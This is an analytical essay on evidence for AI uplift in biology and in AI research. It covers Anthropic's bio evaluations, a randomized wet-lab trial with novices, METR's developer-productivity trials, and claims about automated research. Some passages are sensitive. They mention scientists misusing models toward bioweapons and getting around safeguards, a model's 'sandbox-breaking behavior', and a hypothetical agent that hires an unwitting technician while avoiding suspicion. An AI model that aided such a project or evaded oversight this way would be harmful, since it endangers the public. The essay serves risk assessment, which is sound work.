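In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The forecast had not yet come true by that threshold, though someone who counts any significant help to capable groups could say that it came true early. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an update to the threshold, so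 later verdicts may use a different standard.

Anthropic reached the same verdict in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the details in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had asked participants, including teams of experts, to write research reports with the model's help, on scenarios that included bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the work took two working days, the graders' estimate implies a speed-up of about seven and a half times.

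Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. A test of autonomy on software tasks could not have revealed this combination of strengths and weaknesses.

The exercise measures roughly T for experts, but it replaces H with the opinions of graders and participants. People can misjudge how they would have done without help, so the speed-up is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. The low feasibility scores don't depend on that judgment, so they are a better reason to doubt that the model gave experts a workable route to a novel weapon. But the forecast was a median, meaning the author expected about an even chance of a later date, so missing it by a few months would be only weak evidence against the method.

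The exercise also assumes access to Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations have to apply for the less restricted version. An expert without that access would therefore get less help than the participants did, unless they got around the safeguards.

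Some people with scientific training appear to have sought such help. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* describes the company's later warning to investors that its safeguards against such misuse could fail. These reports are relevant to whether people would try to misuse the models, but they don't measure how much the models would help them.

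### The case for using the horizon anyway

The author had a reasonable argument for looking at software, since AI systems that improve at one kind of difficult task have usually improved at others. Naam reports that among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, was associated with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Scores on virology questions rose steeply during the same years. Someone who learned only that software horizons had quadrupled should therefore expect AI to be more helpful in biology, but couldn't tell by how much.

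The alternatives were also poor. One expert's impressions of Claude Opus 4 were not enough evidence to set a date, and waiting for a good trial would have left policymakers without a forecast. The author stated plainly that time horizons are "at best very weak proxies for biorisk capabilities".

This caveat doesn't change the forecast's dates. The list at the top of the post gives "late 2026" with no range, so anyone who sees only a copy of the list will miss the caveat. The same arithmetic could easily have produced a range. If the horizon in biology could be anything from four times longer than in software to 100 times shorter, the dates run from April 2026 to March 2029. That range is less striking, but it reflects the author's uncertainty much better, even before adding the uncertainty about the laboratory and the choice of 8 hours.

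To justify a precise date, researchers would first need a time horizon for biology, which requires timing experts on harmless research tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. They would then need to run a controlled trial measuring H, T and A for experts on those tasks, and repeat it with several generations of models. If T − H rose predictably as the horizon grew, forecasters could use the horizon to estimate uplift. Some tasks would have to include laboratory work, and the researchers would have to decide beforehand how much help counts as substantial, such as halving the time to a working result. Anthropic's figures of 8.4 and 15 working days could begin such a series, but two estimates without a control group cannot establish a trend.

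### A policy brief that goes from the same trend to misuse

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy organisation, published *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* in March 2025, the same month as METR's paper. The brief reports METR's trend, in which the length of task AI systems complete alone doubles about every seven months. It warns that systems able to handle tasks of four hours or more pose heightened security risks if they are "misaligned, compromised, or maliciously deployed", and that the risks grow at twelve hours. It uses the trend to support a call for governance and safeguards "to prevent misuse and mitigate these escalating risks".

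The brief's step from autonomy to misuse is easier to repair than the biological forecast's. Its examples are mostly about software, such as an agent that finds and exploits security flaws, so they stay within the fields that METR tested and need no laboratory. A criminal could delegate such work if they could get the agent and it complied. The brief could have added these two conditions in a sentence or two.

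The figures of four and twelve hours are harder to defend, because the brief gives no evidence that danger increases at either point. Kwa and colleagues had put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached four hours in mid-2026 and twelve hours in mid-2027. But METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months later. A legislator who treated these lengths as warning lines would have seen both crossed, or nearly so, by February 2026, but would still not have known whether criminals could get the AI agents or whether the agents would comply.

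The closing call also matters because different risks need different safeguards. Refusals and identity checks make it harder for a criminal to use an agent, but they do little to stop an agent from causing harm nobody asked for. To reduce that risk, developers need to limit the agent's permissions, isolate it from other systems and monitor what it does. The brief mentions both dangers, but its final sentence names only misuse. A legislator could respond by requiring companies to check their customers, without adding any controls on the agents that companies run internally.

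## The 2026 laboratory trial that found no significant uplift

Written tests and software tasks don't measure hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to test how much AI models would help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make beginners several times more likely to succeed. But the researchers measured only H and T, so their result does not show how much an AI agent could do in a laboratory without a beginner.

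Two years earlier, a RAND study (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) had found no significant difference in quality between attack plans from teams that used AI models and plans from teams that used the internet alone. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise describes early controlled studies as finding limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do online. Active Site wanted to know what happens when people do the laboratory work, which the RAND study did not require.

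### Eight weeks with and without chatbots

Active Site recruited people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before a statistician randomly assigned them to one of the two groups. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over the eight weeks.

Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask another person for help or study the subject at home. Scientists judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

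The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations turned off. Active Site blocked AI for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. H is therefore much less affected by AI use here than in a study that lets people use an ordinary search engine.

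The three core tasks represent the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA, and produce a virus in cells. They worked with a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the success rates for these tasks and for two simpler ones, pipetting small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.

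| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, which was a significant difference. I treat that result cautiously because the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and because participants knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending.

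Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models than without completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task fails all of its steps, so a modest advantage at the beginning shows up again at each later step. Still, getting more people started is a real benefit, and with more than eight weeks, some of them might have finished a task.

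### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. Their pilot tests suggested success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%.

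The ratio T / H is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. Newcombe's method, a standard calculation for small samples, gives a range for T − H of about −10 to +7 percentage points.

The pilot tests implied a gain of more than 21 points and the forecasters predicted 15, both well outside these intervals. The fivefold ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect worth worrying about is also well outside them. At the control group's success rate, a fivefold uplift would have produced about 25 successes among the people with models, instead of the four observed.

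The models could still have doubled the odds of success, or made people somewhat less likely to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect a true doubling only 36% of the time. They would have needed about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% reliability they had planned for. It is accurate to say that the trial found no significant uplift, but nine successes are too few to conclude that AI does not help beginners in the laboratory.

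The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit happens to match the one from the main comparison. For the whole core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

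The figure of 1.4 is a reasonable best guess, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and most of the successes came from pipetting and cell culture. It probably reflects those two tasks more than joining DNA, where people with models did slightly worse. It is also an average over beginners, so a few of them could have benefited greatly. Hong and colleagues found no group that clearly gained more, but they had enough successes to check this only for cell culture.

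Estimating real-world risk from a laboratory success rate requires an assumption about how the two are related, and some forecasters have supplied one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so the results may not fully explain the agreement.

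### Where the people with models went wrong

Joining DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse. Sixty people in that group requested materials for the task, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so the published results seemed to show that people usually knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes the interpretation of these results. They noticed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. So they read the participants' notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

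| People in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan. Among people with a workable plan, the success rate for the manual part was 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implied.

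This shifts much of the blame from the participants' manual skill to the models' advice, because people choose the pieces and the method at a computer. They have to compare sequences, a task a language model should be able to help with. Hong and colleagues had already seen in the chat records that models frequently produced incorrect sequences. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

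The 41% figure is best read as an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues present it. The 29 people with a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the others, and might also have been better at manual work. If all 31 people with a faulty plan would have failed even with a workable one, the manual success rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. Because of chance, 12 successes in 29 attempts are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

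It is also hard to say how much the model contributed to each failure. A beginner who leaves out half the relevant information will often get a bad answer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 performed poorly on low-quality prompts. People without models had to make the same choices, and slightly more of them succeeded. Bad advice can explain why the models didn't help, but these counts don't show that people would have planned better without it.

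Better advice on this task would have had a limited effect. Suppose all 60 people had received and followed a correct plan, and 41% had succeeded by hand. About 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have finished, compared with 18% of the control group. That is less than a twofold uplift on one of the three core tasks, although a better model might also have helped some of the 17 people who never requested materials.

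Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely, but the newer models' answers are evidence about the quality of the advice, and a forecast of T also depends on how beginners use it. In the study of the virology test, beginners could have gotten better answers from the models than the ones they gave. A new trial would have to show how much the better advice improves beginners' laboratory work.

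### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Many writers on biological weapons regard it as the main obstacle for amateurs, and some of them took the trial as support for this view. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI makes planning easier, but most of the other steps are physical. "AI provides knowledge. It doesn't provide muscle memory", Olvera writes, and cites the trial as the largest test of whether non-experts can acquire the underlying skills.

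Olvera also argues that help with a few steps of a long project changes little. If a project has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is below 1%. That calculation allows one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each, the chance rises to about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Olvera points out that testing takes time, spoils materials and risks discovery. But Active Site's participants could try again after a failure, as an amateur often could, so the chance of finishing depends heavily on whether people can recognise a failure and learn from it.

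In October 2026, SecureBio published a general reply to the tacit knowledge argument, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. In it, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that critics group very different skills under one name. They estimate that people learn manual techniques such as pipetting within days under supervision and within weeks alone, but take years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that "expert judgment skills are legitimate barriers for novices", but argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, so inexperience may be a weak defence for security specialists to rely on.

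They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an annual biological engineering competition. These students had teachers and working laboratories. Their success shows that ordinary people can learn the skills, but it is weaker evidence of what someone could do alone and in secret.

The trial provides better evidence, because nobody taught the participants. Olvera quotes a scientist who calls pipetting "mystical, if not lightly feared", yet 78% of the participants who had only the internet learned to pipette to within 5% of the correct values. More than half of them kept cells alive to the required standard. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and they say the high success rate challenges that assumption. Participants in both groups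 named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone work can replace part of an apprenticeship.

The trial is evidence that beginners face a barrier, since about 94% of them failed to complete the core tasks, but it doesn't show that the barrier is mainly manual skill. When participants tried to join DNA, more of the recorded failures came from faulty plans than from faulty handling. There is no comparable count for virus production, where fewer than one in five succeeded. The cause matters for forecasts because better chatbots would raise T slowly if manual skill were the main obstacle, but T could rise with each new generation of models if the main obstacle were bad advice.

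Participants who used the models more were not more successful at cell culture, and people in the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Both findings could mean that the advice was poor, or that it was sound but little help with manual work. The first finding is weak evidence for either explanation, because people who are struggling tend to ask more questions. A trial that gave some beginners a correct written plan and others only a chatbot would distinguish between the two explanations.

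### What readers claimed, and the step to agents

Active Site wrote that the trial's result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". According to Hindustan Times, Torres thinks the findings should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another senior author, told the same newspaper that nobody should dismiss the fact that some beginners succeeded. In a post for METR (2026), he argued that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests, but that it "only directly addressed a single threat model", meaning one account of who might cause harm and how.

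No known published commentary applies the null result to AI agents working alone. The broadest claim is in a footnote to Righetti's post, where he writes that the trial offers "useful insights for lots of threat models" because scores on many tests rise and fall together across fields, but he doesn't mention agents. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or the effect of adding tools that automate laboratory work.

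The paper therefore doesn't make the reassurance error itself, but its readers easily can. A minister who hears that AI gave no significant help in making a virus may conclude that AI can't yet do laboratory biology. The trial can't support that conclusion, because beginners did the manual work themselves in both groups. Active Site had no group in which an AI system directed a robot or a trained technician.

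In the delegation formula, d was zero for the manual work because the models had no way to do it. When d is zero, T does not depend on A, so a low T is compatible with any value of A for an AI system that has a robot.

The computer work is different because participants could have handed all of it to a model, for example by uploading every sequence and asking for a complete plan. So many ended up with a faulty plan that the trial provides some evidence that the models of mid-2025 were unreliable at this step, at least with the prompts that beginners wrote. This evidence is limited to older models in a chat window, and an agent with DNA analysis software might have done much better even at the time.

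An AI system also wouldn't have to rely on beginners for the lab tasks. If it could hire a trained technician who didn't know the purpose of the work, the success rate on the manual steps should be well above 41%. The AI would still have to plan the whole project, pay for it and avoid suspicion, and Active Site tested none of these abilities.

### AI models with robots

In one demonstration in *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a procedure on a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA. In the trial, beginners who could consult o4-mini and several stronger models succeeded at joining DNA 16% of the time.

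The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the trial's task included several steps before and after the assembly, and a demonstration that something can work does not show how often it works. People also had to provide the robot, and such machines generally need someone to prepare and load the materials. The model replaced the person who writes the procedure and moves the liquids, and Olvera describes moving liquids as a hard skill to acquire.

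The leading agents matched or exceeded experienced biologists on the written tasks in *ABC-Bench*, which don't require a laboratory. *ABC-Bench* excludes attempts in which a model refused, so the scores describe only what agents can do when they comply.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made a procedure for cloning DNA 79 times more efficient. This figure compares the procedure with and without those changes, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 succeeds when working alone or how much better people perform with its help. A model could achieve the same gain by proposing changes while scientists did every experiment by hand.

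GPT-5 had more help from machines in a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory. According to Scientific American, researchers set the objective, GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's system supplied the laboratory. The researchers chose a jellyfish protein that glows green because the glow shows quickly and clearly whether an experiment has worked. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, explained that good experiments are usually hard both to design and to check. The choice of protein had removed most of the difficulty of checking before GPT-5 began.

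In all three results, AI did more of the work than a chatbot could in Active Site's trial. No AI system in them chose a goal, obtained the materials, carried out the whole project and recognised for itself whether it had worked. The results are evidence of high A on parts of laboratory work, under conditions that people arranged.

Some of the evidence is reassuring about agents too. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that automated laboratories are built for particular projects and that experts have to recalibrate them for each new kind of work, so a beginner couldn't simply switch one to a different organism. Olvera expects such laboratories to absorb more of this skill as they become more common, so the protection may not last. For now, an agent that needed such a laboratory would usually depend on an operator who could notice an odd request and refuse it.

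Anthropic's tests with trained biologists suggest a weakness in the models' judgment. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus helped people with doctorates work much faster and write better procedures than those with only the internet, yet every procedure contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged it. An agent that did the same while working alone would have no expert to notice, so these results give more reason to doubt that agents could manage a difficult project than Active Site's trial does.

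The trial's results are also becoming dated. Four new leading models came out while Active Site was preparing them, and it planned to publish a follow-up trial before the end of 2026. A second trial with the same two groups would give a newer value of T for beginners. To measure A, Active Site would have to add a group in which an AI system plans the same tasks and a robot or a trained technician carries out its instructions. It could reuse the existing tasks and standards for success. Righetti puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and writes that most costs of such trials are fixed, so adding another AI model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. Adding a robot or a technician would probably take more work.

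## Programmer trials and agent tests in forecasts of automated AI research

Researchers have many measurements of what AI agents can do on their own in programming, but few in biology. METR published one set in 2025, in its paper on time horizons. Within four months it also published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reported a trial in which AI help made experienced developers slower. Both results bear on forecasts of automated AI research, in which AI systems would do most of the work of building better AI systems.

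### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and the 246 tasks took about two hours each.

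Developers like these finish nearly all such tasks with or without help, so comparing success rates would reveal little. Becker and colleagues compared times instead:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1$$

A negative S means that AI saves time. The developers predicted an S of −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Economics experts had predicted time savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged the effect of AI.

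Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they already knew well.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. AI could well save time for people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and more reliable AI could do the same for the developers in the trial. The sample was small, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. The trial is good evidence that, in early 2025, AI did not give these experts the large time savings predicted.

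### How a slowdown fits with a growing time horizon

When METR reported the slowdown, the time horizons of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the trial, had the longest horizon in METR's March paper, at about 50 minutes.

Success means different things in the two studies. METR's time-horizon tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, while the developers' code had to satisfy the project's reviewers. In early results from Becker and colleagues, agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on some of the same projects. They could often write the core of what a task required, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. An automatic scorer that checks only whether the code works would pass many of these attempts, but a developer would still have to finish them.

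The studies also differ in whose time they measure. Suppose a developer gives a task to an agent and spends c minutes writing the request, waiting and checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails the developer does the task by hand in t minutes. The expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,t$$

which is less than t only if c is less than pt. Take an agent with a two-hour horizon, a p of 0.5 and a c of 15 minutes. Someone new to the code, who needs two hours by hand, now needs 75 minutes on average and saves 38% of the time. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on the company's code, so a developer who knows the project might need only 24 minutes by hand. With the agent this developer needs 27 minutes, which is 12.5% longer. The agent's horizon is two hours in both cases, because METR calculates horizons from the times of people who are new to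 the code.

### What the slowdown says about automated research

In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach cites the trial in arguing that faster code generation doesn't guarantee faster delivery at software companies, because people still have to settle the requirements, review the code and test it. The trial is good evidence for this argument because it measured people who had to do those things.

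AI's failure to speed up programmers doesn't show that automated AI research is far off. Concluding that it does repeats the reassurance error, because it assumes that an AI system can't do a task alone if it doesn't save an expert time on it. In the example above, the agent completes half the tasks alone and still slows down the person who knows the code. The developers lost time on prompting, waiting and reviewing, which an agent working alone would partly avoid.

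The trial does count against some forecasts in a more limited way. Becker and colleagues call the slowdown some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest, and forecasters who treat benchmark scores as performance on real work need to address that. The trial is also directly relevant to any forecast in which AI speeds up human researchers before replacing them. But it dates from early 2025, so it can't show how much AI helps researchers now.

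Forecasters can also misread agent tests. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) uses time horizons to forecast the automation of AI research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, and adds that many of an AI researcher's tasks take a person only a few hours. He describes the horizon as the length of time that AI systems can "work independently". Thomas Kwa rejects that description in a note for METR, because the hours in a horizon measure how long the tasks take people.

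Clark's evidence is at least the right kind, because his premise and his conclusion are both about what AI does without people. The gap in his argument is between METR's self-contained tasks and a research programme in which people collaborate for months and someone has to decide what to study. The date is also very uncertain. Kwa points out that in AI Futures' well-known model of AI timelines, changing one assumption about how quickly horizons will accelerate can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

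### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) announced that the results were unreliable and that it would change the experiment's design.

The main problem was that many developers didn't want to do the control tasks, which had to be completed without AI. More developers declined to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of participants said it had led them to hold back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that barred AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The experiment missed many of the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI, so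 METR thinks it probably understated the time saved.

Even so, the estimates moved towards a benefit. The developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both are null results, since both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that people nevertheless posted that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this partly on conversations with participants and regards its data as very weak evidence for the size of the change.

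Agents that work alone for longer also make it harder to measure how long a developer spends on a task. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent ran, and then had trouble reporting how long the task had taken. A trial that records one person's time on one task suits a chat assistant better than several agents running at once. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It is also considering a return to fixed tasks, so that participants can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most.

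METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. It asked how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The median reported change in speed was 3 times. The changes in value and speed can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and gain little from having it.

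These answers are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

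| Evidence from METR | Period | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | February to June 2025 | 19% more time |
| Second experiment, 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | 18% less time (not significant) |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less time (not significant) |
| Survey of 349 technical workers | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times the value, by their own estimate |

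These rows don't form a trend, because the people, tasks and outcomes differ. METR (2026) used a different method, an exploratory analysis of AI transcripts from seven of its technical staff, and estimated that they were 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they did with a coding agent. It treats those figures as a soft upper limit on the benefit, since doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't mean creating ten times as much value.

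### From a time horizon to research speed

Some forecasters would like to avoid these difficulties by calculating the speed-up from the time horizon. Kwa points out that they would also need data on the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and correcting, and that this time can cancel the gain.

A hypothetical researcher has ten tasks in a 40-hour week. Eight take an hour each and two take 16 hours each. An agent completes all eight short tasks, but the researcher spends half an hour on each writing the request and checking the answer. The researcher also gives the agent the two long tasks, loses two hours on each before noticing that the result is wrong, and then does them without the agent.

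| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eight short tasks | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Two long tasks | 32 hours | 36 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 40 hours |

The agent has completed 80% of the tasks, but the researcher's output has not risen. A researcher who learned to keep the long tasks would finish in 36 hours, which allows 11% more output. If checking took no time, the week's work would take 32 hours and output could rise by 25%. Doubling the agent's horizon from two hours to four would make no difference this week, because none of the tasks takes between two and four hours.

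Real researchers would gain more if they did something else while the agent worked, or used it for tasks they could not have attempted without it. But the need for people to check the agent's work limits the gain in practice. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### What eight times as much code implies

AI companies can also estimate uplift from their own output. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also acknowledged there that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. According to Tom's Hardware, the company called lines of code a poor proxy for output and admitted that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

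Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. He assumed that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the gain is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that people used to spend on it. With an M of 8 and a β of 0.5, U is 2.83. The exponent reflects diminishing returns, since more code is worth less if the thinking and the experiments don't grow with it. Kwa also varied how easily code can substitute for other work, and U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range he found most plausible.

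The result depends much more on β, which Kwa is very uncertain about. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time on code, U is 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3. Code quality also matters. In the first METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for their tasks when they could use AI, though the estimate is imprecise. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps least with the most important code then gives a U of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that barely matters. Kwa's personal estimate is about 2.5, which others at METR dispute.

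This estimate is much higher than anything METR has measured in an experiment, but it is for a company with unusually good access to AI, in a later year. It also relies on lines of code, a measure that Becker and colleagues had avoided because AI can increase it without making anyone more productive.

### Anthropic's test for a doubled pace

Anthropic uses a different measure to judge whether AI is accelerating its research dangerously. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company wrote that it was well short of "a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. This is a claim about uplift for a whole company. Anthropic made the assessment itself and, as Kwa points out, has not published its method.

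A large gain for each researcher doesn't contradict the claim, because AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$R = U^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Here R is the overall pace relative to before, and C is the growth in computing power. If C stays at 1, so that the formula counts only the contribution of AI, a U of 2.83 gives an R of 1.77. Doubling the pace would take a U of about 3.5. The eightfold figure comes from the second quarter of 2026, after the system card. In the first quarter, code increased 5.8-fold, which gives an R of about 1.6 by the same method. It is fair to call that short of a doubling, though "well short" is more debatable.

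Kwa doesn't find this reassuring, because a threshold that requires researchers to become three and a half times as productive might be crossed only when AI has automated more than 90% of coding. By then, growth in computing power could already have made progress much faster.

METR raised a related objection to Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. METR said the company's argument missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated. Evidence that a model can't do the whole job alone is evidence of a low A, but the good adviser in the opening section also had a low A. METR also doubted the company's staff survey, since its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

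### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so a system could meet it while failing most tasks of that length.

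OpenAI judged its progress from its own records. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of AI a day. These figures measure how much work people give to agents. An agent that spends eight hours on something a person could do in one hour still adds a full day to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explains that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

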